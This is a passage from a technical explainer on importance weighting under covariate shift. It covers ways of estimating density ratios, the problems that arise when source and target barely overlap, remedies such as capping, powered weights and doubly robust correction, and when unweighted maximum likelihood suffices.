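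Dropping features instead can restore overlap but may break the covariate shift assumption. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains the same conflict for treatment studies, where adding features usually makes it more plausible that the analysis accounts for every relevant difference between the groups, but also makes the groups easier to tell apart. The conflict disappears if the shift acts only through a few features. It also disappears if the label depends only on a summary of the features that overlaps well between source and deployment, since inputs with the same summary are then interchangeable. The developer has to know that summary in advance, because a feature that doesn't affect labels in the source may still affect them for inputs the source never produces.

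## How are the weights found when the density ratio is unknown?

Most developers have to estimate w from two samples of inputs, n from the source and m from the target. They can estimate the densities p and q separately and divide, but division magnifies errors wherever q is small. If p = 0.10 and q = 0.01 at some input, the true weight is 10, but an error of 0.005 in the estimate of q changes it to 20 or 6.7. Where q is 0.5, the same error changes the weight by only 1%. The largest weights belong to inputs with a small q, so the estimate is worst for the examples that are weighted most heavily.

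Density estimation is also hard because the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. Sugiyama and colleagues tested the approach on a standard normal source and a target shifted by one standard deviation in the first coordinate only, with 100 source inputs, 1,000 target inputs and up to 20 coordinates. The true ratio depends only on the first coordinate, and d2 is 2.7 regardless of the number of coordinates. Dividing the density estimates still gave errors that rose sharply as coordinates were added. Methods that estimate the ratio directly had smaller errors when suitably tuned, because they don't have to model coordinates whose densities cancel in the ratio, while separate density estimates have to model every coordinate.

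### Fitting the ratio directly

Kernel mean matching (KMM), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, chooses the weights so that averages over the weighted source sample match averages over the target sample. Matching the average of each feature is not enough, since Kimura and Hino note that a finite number of matched averages may not lead to the true ratio. KMM therefore uses a kernel K(x, x′), a measure of how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), whose width is σ. Write Φ(x) for the function that gives the similarity of x to every possible input. KMM minimises

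‖(1/n) · Σ wᵢ·Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) · Σ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖²,

where xᵢ are the source inputs and x′ⱼ the target inputs. Each weight must lie between 0 and a chosen maximum, and the weights must average about 1. With a Gaussian kernel, two distributions that have the same average Φ are identical, so exact matching of the full distributions would give the true ratio.

Sugiyama and colleagues proposed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). It treats ŵ·q as an estimate of p, where ŵ is the fitted ratio, and minimises the KL divergence of p from this estimate:

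Σ p·ln(p/(ŵ·q)) = Σ p·ln w − Σ p·ln ŵ.

The first term on the right does not depend on ŵ. KLIEP therefore maximises the average of ln ŵ over the target inputs, while requiring ŵ to be non-negative and to average 1 over the source inputs. The fitted ratio is a sum of Gaussian kernels centred on target inputs, which makes it most flexible where large weights are likely.

Least-squares fitting minimises the source average of (ŵ − w)². This seems to require w, but Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, show how w drops out:

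1. Expanding the square gives the source averages of ŵ², −2·ŵ·w and w².
2. A source average of w times anything is a target average, so the middle term is −2 times the target average of ŵ.
3. The last term does not depend on ŵ, which leaves (source average of ŵ²) − 2 · (target average of ŵ).

In the easy/hard example, all three methods give weights of 5/9 and 5 if the samples contain the two kinds of input in exactly the expected proportions. The methods differ when inputs are continuous and no value occurs twice. Some limit on ŵ is then essential, because otherwise the least-squares objective decreases without bound as ŵ grows at the target inputs while ŵ stays at zero at the source inputs.

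For kernel methods, the width σ sets much of this limit. In a one-feature example, Sugiyama and colleagues found that a narrow kernel made the KLIEP ratio fluctuate wildly and a wide one smoothed it too much. KLIEP can compare widths by their average ln ŵ on held-out target inputs. KMM can't make this comparison because it gives weights only at the training inputs. Weighted cross-validation can't choose the width either, because it needs the weights first.

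In tests on nine benchmark datasets, with 100 training examples each and deliberately simple models, KLIEP reduced the test error by 5% on average compared with no weighting. KMM's results ranged from a 2% reduction to a 20% increase, depending on the width. Dividing two density estimates increased the error by 7%.

### Using a classifier

The fourth method pools the two samples and trains a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that a pooled input x came from the target. The weight follows from the classifier's odds:

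1. At x, the pool contains target and source inputs in the proportion m·p(x) to n·q(x).
2. The odds that x came from the target are therefore c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = (m/n) · w(x).
3. Multiplying by n/m corrects for the sample sizes: w(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 source inputs and 200 target inputs from the easy/hard problem, so that n/m = 5:

| | Source inputs | Target inputs | c | Odds | Weight |
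|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 100 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Hard | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

Leaving out the correction would make every weight five times too small, although self-normalisation would cancel the mistake.

Any classifier that outputs probabilities will do, and ordinary cross-validation can tune it. Logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a linear function of the features, has exactly the right form for two normal distributions with the same covariance, but it increased the average error by 7% in the benchmark tests above. The probabilities have to be right, which classification accuracy doesn't guarantee. A classifier that gave easy inputs a c of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would still assign them to the source, so its accuracy would be the same, but their weight would be 2.1 instead of 0.56.

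Estimated weights are sometimes better than true ones. In the easy/hard example, the estimated weight of hard inputs is their share of the target divided by their share of the source sample, so if the sample has too many hard inputs, each one gets less weight. With 1,000 source examples and accurate target shares, the standard error of the estimated risk is 2.3 percentage points with estimated weights and 2.7 with true ones. This may be why estimated weights did slightly better than true ones in the experiments by Maia Polo and Vicente.

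### Nearly separable samples

When the source and target barely overlap, the classifier is almost certain about most inputs, and small errors in its probabilities become large errors in the weights. With samples of equal size, the weight is w = c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the input came from the target. Increasing c by 0.009 raises the weight from 1 to 1.04 if c starts at 0.5, but from 99 to 999 if c starts at 0.99.

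The usual training objective, the log loss, hardly penalises such errors. If the true probability is 0.999, an estimate of 0.99 makes the weight ten times too small but adds only 0.007 to the expected loss. The same tenfold error at an input with a weight of 1 would add 0.55. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the problem with a one-parameter model, whose loss becomes flatter around its minimum as the two distributions move apart.

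*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers a target centred at a point m and a source centred at −m, both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The true log-ratio is a line with slope 2m. But if some threshold separates the two samples perfectly, logistic regression can always reduce its loss by making the slope steeper, so the best fit has an infinite slope. With centres at 3 and −3 and 100 inputs from each distribution, such a threshold exists at least 76% of the time. As the slope grows, the fitted weight of every source input tends to zero. A penalty on the slope would keep it finite, but the weights would then depend mainly on the size of the penalty.

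More data reduces the error only slowly, which *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls the "density-chasm" problem. In a one-dimensional example with a correctly specified model, exponential increases in sample size reduced the estimation error only linearly. The paper proposes constructing a chain of intermediate distributions, estimating the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiplying the results. With centres at −3 and 3, five evenly spaced intermediate distributions would replace one slope of 6 with six slopes of 1.

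*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier in the chain is trained on two neighbouring distributions but applied to inputs from the original two, where it can be inaccurate. The paper proposes replacing the chain with a single classifier that has more than two classes. Another option is to estimate the ratio in a learned representation of the inputs.

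Estimating the ratio more accurately does not help when the two distributions barely overlap. With centres at −3 and 3, d2 is about 4 × 10¹⁵, so even the exact weights would be useless at any realistic sample size. Estimated weights can also hide the lack of overlap. If a penalty keeps every fitted probability between 0.1 and 0.9, no weight can exceed 9 when the samples are of equal size, and the effective sample size may be large despite the poor overlap.

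KMM and KLIEP can also hide the absence of some target inputs from the source by forcing the weights to average about 1. Like self-normalisation, this removes the shortfall that would reveal the missing inputs. The classifier method doesn't constrain the average, so if the source contained no hard inputs, it would correctly give easy inputs a weight of 0.5, whereas KMM and KLIEP would give them about 1. The earlier check, training a classifier to tell source from target inputs, is therefore worth making even when KMM or KLIEP supplies the weights.

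### How errors in the weights affect the predictor

In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) analysed how much a predictor changes when estimated weights replace the true ones. They call a learning algorithm distributionally β-stable if changing the weights on a fixed training sample changes the loss on any example by at most β times the distance between the two sets of weights. Each set of weights sums to one, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between them.

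They prove that this holds for algorithms that minimise the weighted loss plus λ·‖h‖², where ‖h‖ measures the complexity of the predictor in terms of a kernel. Examples are kernel ridge regression and support vector regression. Suppose that the kernel never exceeds 1 and that the loss changes by at most σ per unit change in the prediction. (This σ is not the kernel width.) Let h and h′ be the predictors trained with the two sets of weights, and let D be the distance between the sets. The proof runs as follows:

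1. Each predictor minimises its own objective. Comparing the two objectives at h and h′ gives 2λ·‖h′ − h‖² ≤ σ · D · (largest difference between their predictions).
2. Because the kernel never exceeds 1, the predictions differ by at most ‖h′ − h‖. Dividing by this gives ‖h′ − h‖ ≤ σ·D/(2λ).
3. The losses differ by at most σ times this amount, so β is at most σ²/(2λ).

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, moving 1% of the total weight from one group of examples to another gives D = 0.02 and changes the loss on any example by at most 0.1. A smaller penalty λ makes the predictor more sensitive to errors in the weights. The result compares the predictor only with the one the true weights would have produced, which may be poor if d2 is large.

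Cortes and colleagues then apply the result to two ways of estimating weights. In their setting, the labelled examples are a biased selection from a larger set of m target inputs. The cluster-based method divides the inputs into k groups and weights each labelled example by the number of inputs in its group divided by the number of labelled ones. If selection is equally likely for all members of a group, then with probability at least 1 − δ the difference in target risk due to errors in the weights is at most about

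(σ²·B²/(2λ)) · √((ln 2k + ln(1/δ))/m₀),

where m₀ is the number of inputs in the smallest group and B is the largest inverse selection probability, true or estimated. The accuracy therefore depends on the smallest group and not on the total number of inputs. If the lowest selection probability halves, B² quadruples, and offsetting this would take 16 times as many inputs in the smallest group.

The bound for KMM is proportional to √(B²/n + 1/m) times the square root of the kernel matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The condition number becomes very large when some training inputs are nearly identical. Ignoring constants, the cluster bound shrinks faster once m exceeds B·ln k times the smallest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is at most 1 for a Gaussian kernel.

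They compared the methods on nine regression datasets, using support vector regression and the leaves of a decision tree as clusters. The errors below are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the labels, averaged here over the nine datasets:

| Weights | Average error | Datasets with a lower error than without weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | |
| True | 0.46 | 9 |
| Cluster-based | 0.49 | 9 |
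| KMM | 0.58 | 5 |

The cluster-based weights beat KMM on seven datasets and the true weights on two. The test favoured weighting, because for each dataset the experimenters tried ten selection rules and kept the one for which the true weights helped most. They also fixed KMM's kernel width because they had no principled way to tune it, which may have hurt its results.

### Ratios without a maximum

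Sugiyama and colleagues proved that KLIEP converges if the true ratio lies between two positive constants. Even two normal distributions with different means violate this condition. Recent work replaces it with conditions on how quickly large weights become rare.

Xu and colleagues assume that w is sub-exponential under the source, meaning that the probability of a weight above t falls at least exponentially in t. An example is a source with density exp(−x) and a target with density x·exp(−x) for positive x. The weight is then x, which has no maximum but exceeds t with probability exp(−t). The inputs must also be sub-exponential, and w must grow no faster than a power of the input's size. With n inputs from each distribution, a neural network fitted by least squares then has a mean squared error over the source of order

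n^(−2b/(d + 2b)),

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and b measures the smoothness of w. This is nearly the best possible rate. For d = 10 and b = 2, halving the typical error takes about 128 times as much data. The logarithmic factors are far from negligible, since the bound includes ln n to a power above 8, which is more than a billion for n = 1,000,000. The corresponding result for the log loss also requires 1/w to be sub-exponential, so that very small weights are rare too.

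Xu and colleagues point out that two normal distributions with the same variance and different means do not meet the sub-exponential condition, because the weight is then the exponential of a normal variable. (For some shifts, they also find that weighting is unnecessary.) *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* makes a weaker assumption about the tail, which is that the source average of w^r is finite for some r above 2. Shifted normal distributions satisfy this for every r, although the theory also assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region. The method has three steps:

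1. Estimate the relative ratio φ = w/(αw + 1 − α), which compares the target with a mixture of source and target. It can't exceed 1/α, where α is the target's share of the mixture.
2. Cap the estimate at the value of φ that corresponds to a chosen maximum weight.
3. Convert it back with w = (1 − α)·φ/(1 − α·φ).

When α = 1/2, φ is twice the probability that a classifier would estimate from samples of equal size. Converting φ to a weight therefore magnifies errors at large weights, just as computing the classifier's odds does. The cap limits these errors, and it rises with the sample size so that the bias it causes tends to zero.

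With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the root mean squared error over the source is of order m^(−(1 − 4/r)·s/(2s + 1)), where s measures the smoothness of φ. The exponent is negative only if r is above 4, so the bound does not establish convergence for r between 2 and 4. When every moment is finite, regression with the estimated weights can come arbitrarily close to the best possible rate if m grows at least as fast as n^(1 + 1/(2s)), where n is now the number of labelled examples. At s = 1/2, the lowest smoothness covered, using ten times as many labelled examples requires a hundred times as many unlabelled inputs.

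### Estimating a single target average

Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, study a simpler task, which is to estimate the target average of one function with values between −1 and 1, such as the loss of a fixed predictor. They show that dividing two density estimates can work after all if one discards source examples with an estimated weight above some limit B. Their result has three conditions:

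- At most a fraction ε of the target has a true weight above B/4.
- The estimate of p is within ε of the truth in total variation, defined here as the integral of the absolute difference.
- The estimate of q is within ε/B of the truth.

About B²/ε² labelled examples then give an error of order ε, though order B/ε² should be enough, because weights that never exceed B and average about 1 have a second moment of at most about B. The limit B on the weights also makes division safe, since an error in q can bias the result by at most B times the size of that error.

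When a fraction 2ε of the target has weights above B, any method needs at least order B/ε labelled examples to reach an error of ε, even if p and q are known exactly. For the earlier region with 5% of the target and a weight of 5,000, an error of 2.5 percentage points requires about 200,000 examples, up to a constant factor. This agrees with the earlier minimum of about 100,000.

For two d-dimensional normal distributions that are close together, learning both densities and estimating the average to within error ε takes order d²/ε² examples, or d/ε² if both covariance matrices are known to be the identity. If the weights were known, order 1/ε² examples would be enough. Estimating the densities separately is therefore practical when the distributions belong to a family that is easy to learn, but not necessarily for high-dimensional data in general.

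Adil and Błasiok also give a guarantee for logistic regression when p and q belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal, Poisson and gamma distributions. The number of examples grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. The high power comes from a chain of conversions:

1. Since d2 is the average of w over the target, at most a fraction ε of the target has a weight above d2/ε. B is therefore of order d2/ε.
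2. The implied estimate of q must be accurate to ε/B, which is of order ε²/d2.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(2·KL), so a KL divergence of order ε⁴/d2² is small enough.
4. The classifier's excess log loss limits this divergence and shrinks as 1/√n, so n must be of order d2⁴/ε⁸.

For normal distributions with known identity covariance, a sharper analysis shows that the same method needs only about d/ε² examples, or d·ln d if that is larger. Much of the larger sample size in the general result therefore comes from its looser proof.

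They are also sceptical of the standard theory for KMM, because it does not explain why KMM often does better in practice than a much simpler method with the same guarantee. The simpler method learns the function from the source without weights, then averages its predictions over the target inputs. (Doubly robust methods combine this approach with weighting.) For either method, the guarantee requires about (MB/ε)² labelled source examples and (M/ε)² target inputs if w is at most B and the function has complexity at most M in terms of the kernel.

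## Which remedies reduce the variance, and what bias do they add?

When the weights vary too much, a developer can replace w with a less variable weight u. The weighted average of the losses then estimates something slightly different from the target risk. Cortes and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts:

R(h) − (weighted empirical risk with u) = [source average of (w − u) × loss] + [source average of u × loss − its sample average].

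The first bracket is the bias, which more data does not reduce. The second is sampling error, and for a loss between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/n times the source average of u². The 2010 bound for a whole class of predictors has the same two parts, with the second moment of u × loss in place of d2.

### Capping

The most common substitute is a cap, u = min(w, θ), for some threshold θ. Only inputs with weights above θ contribute to the bias:

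1. Bias = Σ q(x) · (w(x) − θ) · L(x), summed over inputs with w > θ
2. = Σ p(x) · (1 − θ/w(x)) · L(x), because q = p/w

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, capping the weights w at θ can only lower the expected estimate, by at most the share of the target distribution where w exceeds θ. The variance with n training samples is at most θ/n, because the square of the capped weight never exceeds θ·w and w averages 1 over the training distribution.

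In the easy/hard example, a cap of 2 reduces the weight of hard inputs from 5 to 2, and the expected estimate falls from 16% to 7%. With 20 examples, the cap reduces the root mean squared error from 19 percentage points to 12. With 1,000 examples, it raises the error from 2.7 points to 9.1. The two errors are equal at about 75 examples, so a fixed cap eventually increases the error as the data grow.

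A cap that rises with n avoids this. The inequality 1 − θ/w ≤ w/(4θ) limits the bias to d2/(4θ), since the mean of w over the target is d2. If θ = √(n·d2/ln(1/δ)), the bias is at most a quarter of √(d2·ln(1/δ)/n). Bernstein's inequality then applies even if w has no maximum, and the total error in either direction exceeds 2.4·√(d2·ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. For d2 = 2.78, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the cap is 63. The margin is about 0.10, compared with 0.53 from Chebyshev's inequality for uncapped weights. Capping can protect against rare, very large overestimates even when the weights are exact.

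### Powers of the weight

Another substitute is w^λ, where λ ranges from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting). For intermediate values, the weighted source sample represents a distribution between the source and the target, proportional to p^λ · q^(1−λ). In the easy/hard example, λ = 0.5 gives a mix with 25% hard inputs, compared with 10% in the source and 50% in the target. The self-normalised estimate of the risk is then 9% on average, and the ESS rises from 36% of n to 80%.

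For least-squares regression with known weights, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* proves that the fitted coefficients converge to the best coefficients for this intermediate distribution. Their variance depends on averages of w^(2λ), so it usually grows with the power λ. A low power adds bias only if the model is misspecified, because the best coefficients for a correctly specified model are the same at every power.

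Suppose that a straight line is fitted to y = x², the source is a standard normal distribution, and the target is the same distribution moved by one standard deviation. The intermediate distribution is then normal with mean λ, and the best line for it has slope 2λ and intercept 1 − λ². Its squared error on the target exceeds that of the best line for the target by 4(1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴:

| Power λ | Excess squared error from bias | ESS as a share of n |
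|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 1 | 0 | 37% |

Increasing the power on the importance weights from 0 to 0.5 removes nearly four-fifths of the excess error and reduces the effective sample size by 22%. Increasing it from 0.5 to 1 removes the rest of the excess error but reduces the effective sample size by another 41 percentage points. With few or noisy examples, the best power can easily be below 1.

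### Averaging within quantiles

Cortes and colleagues also tried sorting the inputs by weight, dividing them into equal groups, and giving every input the average weight of its group. This ranges from no weighting, with a single group, to full weighting, with one input per group. The second moment of the weights falls by their average variance within the groups. The bias is the average covariance between weight and loss within the groups, so it is zero if the two are uncorrelated in every group.

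They compared this scheme with three others on their circle-classification task, with a source standard deviation 0.75 times the target's. Training sets ranged from 20 to 2,000 points, and they chose the number of groups by ten-fold cross-validation. Quantile weights converged faster than plain importance weights. Capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse.

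The weights in this experiment were exact, so the large ones carried information about the target. For two normal distributions in the plane with the same centre and this ratio of standard deviations, the 1% of source points with the largest weights represent 7.5% of the target. Capping the weights discards part of that share, while grouping them by quantile spreads it among neighbouring points. The evidence comes from one small task, and Cortes and colleagues call their exploration preliminary.

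They expect capping to be more useful when large weights result from estimation error. In the earlier example, a small error in a classifier's probability turned a weight of 99 into 999. Capping it at 150 would bring it much closer to the true weight, reducing bias as well as variance. A developer who sees only the estimated weights can't easily tell whether a large weight is correct or the result of estimation error.

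### Choosing how much to correct

Weighted cross-validation is the usual way to choose a power or a cap. The held-out losses must be weighted by the full w, even if training uses w^λ. Otherwise each power would be scored on a different intermediate distribution, and the scores would not reflect the bias.

The scores therefore have the variance that the remedy was meant to avoid. In the earlier example with ten coordinates shifted by one standard deviation, a million source examples are equivalent to about 45 target examples. An estimated error rate of 16% would have a standard error of roughly 5.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish powers whose risks differ by a point or two. Comparing the candidates on the same held-out examples cancels some of this error, but not the part that comes from heavily weighted inputs on which their predictions disagree.

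Cross-validation can also favour too little correction. In the earlier example of a rare region with weight 5,000, about 90% of samples of 10,000 contain no input from the region. Every candidate's score then leaves out errors in that region, so the comparison does not penalise the bias from a low power or a low cap.

A simpler rule is to take the largest power that keeps the ESS above a chosen share of n. Such a choice matters, for example, when predicting a quasar's redshift, a measure of how far the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, from its brightness at different wavelengths. Valença, Nakazono and colleagues (2026) compare eleven ways of doing this in *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts*. Exact redshifts require a spectrum, which is expensive to obtain. The 135,164 labelled quasars are not a random sample of the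 population, because survey areas, brightness limits and colour cuts influenced which ones astronomers measured. The team estimated the weights using a classifier and 121,626 candidates without confirmed spectra, then reported both ordinary and weighted scores on 13,538 test quasars.

With 39 features, full weights could leave very few effective examples. If keeping the ESS at 30% of n required a power of 0.36, and the logarithms of the weights were roughly normal, the full weights would have a d2 of about 10,800, because a power of λ multiplies ln d2 by λ². The 13,538 test quasars would then be equivalent to about one target quasar with full weights and about 4,100 quasars with the reduced weights. But those 4,100 would represent the intermediate population rather than the target. For two normal distributions that differ only in their means, a power of 0.36 moves the mean just over a third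 of the way to the target mean. The ESS does not measure this bias, only precision.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* avoids choosing a single power. It fits a linear model at each of several powers from 0 to 1 and averages the coefficients. To choose the proportions of the average, it needs an estimate of each average's target risk, which it gets without target labels:

1. Let a be the averaged fit and b an unbiased estimate of the best linear fit for the target. The expected squared distance between their predictions on target inputs equals the excess risk of a, minus twice the covariance of a and b, plus the variance of b.
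2. The variance of b is the same for every choice of a, so it does not affect the comparison.
3. Adding back twice the covariance, which depends on the noise level and the inputs, leaves the excess risk plus a constant.
4. No exactly unbiased fit is usually available, so the fully weighted fit serves as b.

If the model is misspecified, the excess risk of the selected average approaches that of the best possible average as the samples grow. If the model is correct, using a larger penalty in step 3 that grows with the sample size moves nearly all the weight to powers near zero. In the paper's simulations and data application, averaging often did better than rules that select one power.

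The theory assumes that the true weights have a maximum and that errors in estimating them are negligible. It also uses the fully weighted fit as its reference point. When d2 is very large, that fit is the noisiest candidate, so averaging seems better suited to moderate shifts than to severe ones.

### Weighting only what a regression misses

Capping and powers change the weights. Doubly robust correction instead shrinks the quantity to which the weights apply. The developer first fits a regression ĝ that predicts the outcome of interest, such as the label or the loss of a fixed predictor. The estimate of its target average is then

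(1/m) · Σ ĝ(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · (yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ)),

where x′ⱼ are the m unlabelled target inputs and yᵢ are the outcomes in the source. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, derive this formula in two ways. Starting from the plain weighted estimate, it subtracts a correlated quantity with mean zero, which lowers the variance. Starting from the regression's average prediction on the target, it adds a weighted estimate of the regression's bias.

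If g is the true expected outcome and û is any substitute for the weight, the bias is the source average of (w − û) · (g − ĝ). This is the bias from the start of the section, with the regression's error in place of the loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the product of the root mean squared errors of the weights and the regression. The method is called doubly robust because the bias is zero if either the weights or the regression is exact.

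Suppose that in the easy/hard example a regression predicts error rates of 3% and 25%, when the true rates are 2% and 30%. The regression alone estimates the target risk at 14%, and weighting alone, with a cap of 2, estimates it at 7%. Combining them gives 14.5%, which is 1.5 points below the true 16%.

The reduction in variance is smaller. With exact weights, 1,000 source examples and plentiful target inputs, the standard error falls from 2.7 points to 2.3. The regression can predict how often the predictor fails on hard inputs, but not which ones, and this remaining randomness is still multiplied by a weight of 5. The gain is much larger when the inputs nearly determine the outcome.

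Lam and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate than the best known rate for KMM when the true regression function is too irregular for the kernel. For one degree of smoothness, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/6) when both samples have size n, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 64 times. Reaching this rate requires a tuning parameter that depends on the unknown smoothness, but a simpler choice still matches KMM's rate.

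Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse a version for training a predictor h. It minimises

(1/n) · Σ ŵ(xᵢ) · [(yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² − (ĝ(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))²] + (1/m) · Σ (ĝ(x′ⱼ) − h(x′ⱼ))².

The last sum trains h on target inputs that the regression has labelled. The first sum uses the weighted source data to correct the errors in those labels.

Their general bound limits the excess target risk to four times the product of the two root mean squared errors, plus terms for sampling error and the complexity of the class. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), their product shrinks like n^(−1/2). With plain weighting, the error in the weights alone would have to shrink like n^(−1/2) to match that rate.

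The first bound has large constants. With labels and predictions between −1 and 1, a largest fitted weight of 5, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples from each distribution, one of its sampling terms is 4.1, which already exceeds the maximum possible excess risk of 4. A second bound, for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, shrinks like 1/n no matter how inaccurate the weights and the regression are, but its constant grows with the square of the largest fitted weight. Both bounds assume that the model class contains the true regression function, so neither covers the misspecified models for which Shimodaira proposed weighting.

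Doubly robust correction also can't help in regions where the source has no inputs. There are no residuals to weight there, so the estimate in those regions depends entirely on how well the regression extrapolates.

### Discarding features that do not affect the label

Since extra features can raise d2 but never lower it, a developer can also reduce the variance by computing the weights from fewer features. Maia Polo and Vicente tested this on the ten datasets where weighting with all the features had usually done worse than no weighting. They added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased the estimated mutual information with the label, a measure of how much the features reveal about it. They stopped when the increase fell below 1% or they had 15 features. They then trained decision trees on the selected features with estimated weights. Averaged over the ten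 datasets, the test errors relative to unweighted training were:

| Features | Weights | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | True | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| All | Estimated | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Selected | Estimated | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Training on selected features with estimated weights beat training on all features with true weights on each of the 20 tasks. It also beat unweighted training on nine regression tasks and six classification tasks. However, Maia Polo and Vicente did not test selected features without weights, so some of the improvement may come from giving the trees fewer irrelevant features.

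In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) replace selection with a learned representation, a function U(x) that condenses each input into a few numbers. They train it on labelled source data, estimate the ratio of U's target density to its source density, and train a weighted predictor on U. The representation is sufficient if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once U is known.

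The true weight for U is the average of w(x) over source inputs with the same U, just as a quantile weight averages over inputs with similar weights. If U is a sufficient representation, this averaging adds no bias, because the inputs it combines have the same label distribution. The variance of weight × loss falls by the source average of loss² × Var(w | U). In the earlier example with an irrelevant time stamp, weighting by difficulty alone reduces d2 from 7.7 back to 2.78.

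Jiao and colleagues prove that the reduction in variance can carry over to the trained predictor. In one of their models, each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source, its density in the target is 1 + τ(2x − 1), and only one feature affects the label. For the simplest class of predictors, which assign the same probability to every input, weighting on all the features multiplies the leading term of the excess risk by 1 + τ²/3 for each irrelevant feature. Ten such features with τ = 0.9 multiply it by about 11. Weighting on the learned representation avoids this factor, and identifying the relevant feature takes only on the order of ln n extra labelled examples.

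Their experiments include an unweighted control that uses the same representation. The table gives accuracy on the target, in percent:

| Dataset | Weights from representation | Weights from all features | No weights | All features, no representation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (simulated) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
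| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech (images) | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Weights estimated from the representation improved accuracy by 1.6 to 11.4 points over no weights. Weights estimated from all features sometimes gave no benefit, and they lowered accuracy on the Moon data. The experiments used estimated weights raised to a power, so they do not directly test the theory for full weights. With pretrained image networks, the method was 10 to 17 points less accurate than ordinary training on three of the four Office-Caltech target domains.

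Dropping features can break the covariate shift assumption, as Maia Polo and Vicente acknowledge. Jiao and colleagues account for this in their general bound with the average difference between the source and target label probabilities given U. Estimating that difference would require target labels.

Selecting features by their relation to the label reduces but does not remove the risk of dropping one that matters in the target, because the labels all come from the source. Suppose the inputs have two independent yes/no features, A and B. The label equals A when B is "no" and the opposite of A when B is "yes". A is "yes" half the time in both distributions, while B is "yes" for 0.05% of the source and 50% of the target. Adding B to A increases the mutual information with the label by only 0.6% in the source, so a rule that stops adding features when the gain falls below 1% would discard B.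 Every weight would then equal 1, which would reduce the second moment of the weights from 500 to 1 and raise the ESS to 100% of n. But a predictor that uses only A would have an error rate of 0.05% on the source and 50% on the target.

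## When does unweighted training do as well or better?

In some problems it is better to drop the weights entirely, because unweighted training already leads to the right predictor and the weights only add noise. Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that this is true in large samples when the model is correctly specified.

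### A constant and a line

Suppose the label equals x plus noise with variance 1. The source is a standard normal distribution, and the target is the same distribution shifted by one standard deviation, so d2 is 2.72.

First fit a constant, which is a misspecified model. The best constant is the average label, which is 0 on the source and 1 on the target. Unweighted least squares converges to 0 and weighted least squares to 1, so weighting changes the answer. Now fit a line. The best line is y = x on both distributions, and both methods converge to it. The table gives the expected squared error on the target, in large samples, beyond that of the best predictor of the same form:

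| Model | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 + 2/n | 8.2/n |
| Line | 3/n | 8.2/n |

For the line, weighting needs 2.72 times as many examples to reach the same error, a factor of exactly d2.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for why a correct model has the same best parameter everywhere:

1. Fix an input x. The expected log-likelihood of its label is highest at the true parameter. Any other parameter falls short by the KL divergence between the two label distributions at x, which is never negative.
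2. This holds at every x, so the true parameter is also best on average over any distribution of inputs.

A constant model fails at step 1. The best constant is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the best constant overall depends on how common each input is.

Real models are rarely exactly right, but a model that is only slightly wrong may not justify weighting. Suppose the true relation is slightly curved, with the label equal to x + 0.05x² plus noise. The bias of the unweighted line adds 0.0125 to its target error, however large the sample. Weighting removes this bias but adds about 5/n in variance, where n is the number of training examples, so it gives the lower error only when n is above roughly 400. If the coefficient of x² is 0.01, the threshold is about 10,000.

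### Maximum likelihood for correct models

Shimodaira's result applies in the limit of large samples and compares only different weightings of the likelihood. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extend it to finite samples and to all estimators in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They measure error by the excess risk, the amount by which the expected negative log-likelihood on the target exceeds its minimum.

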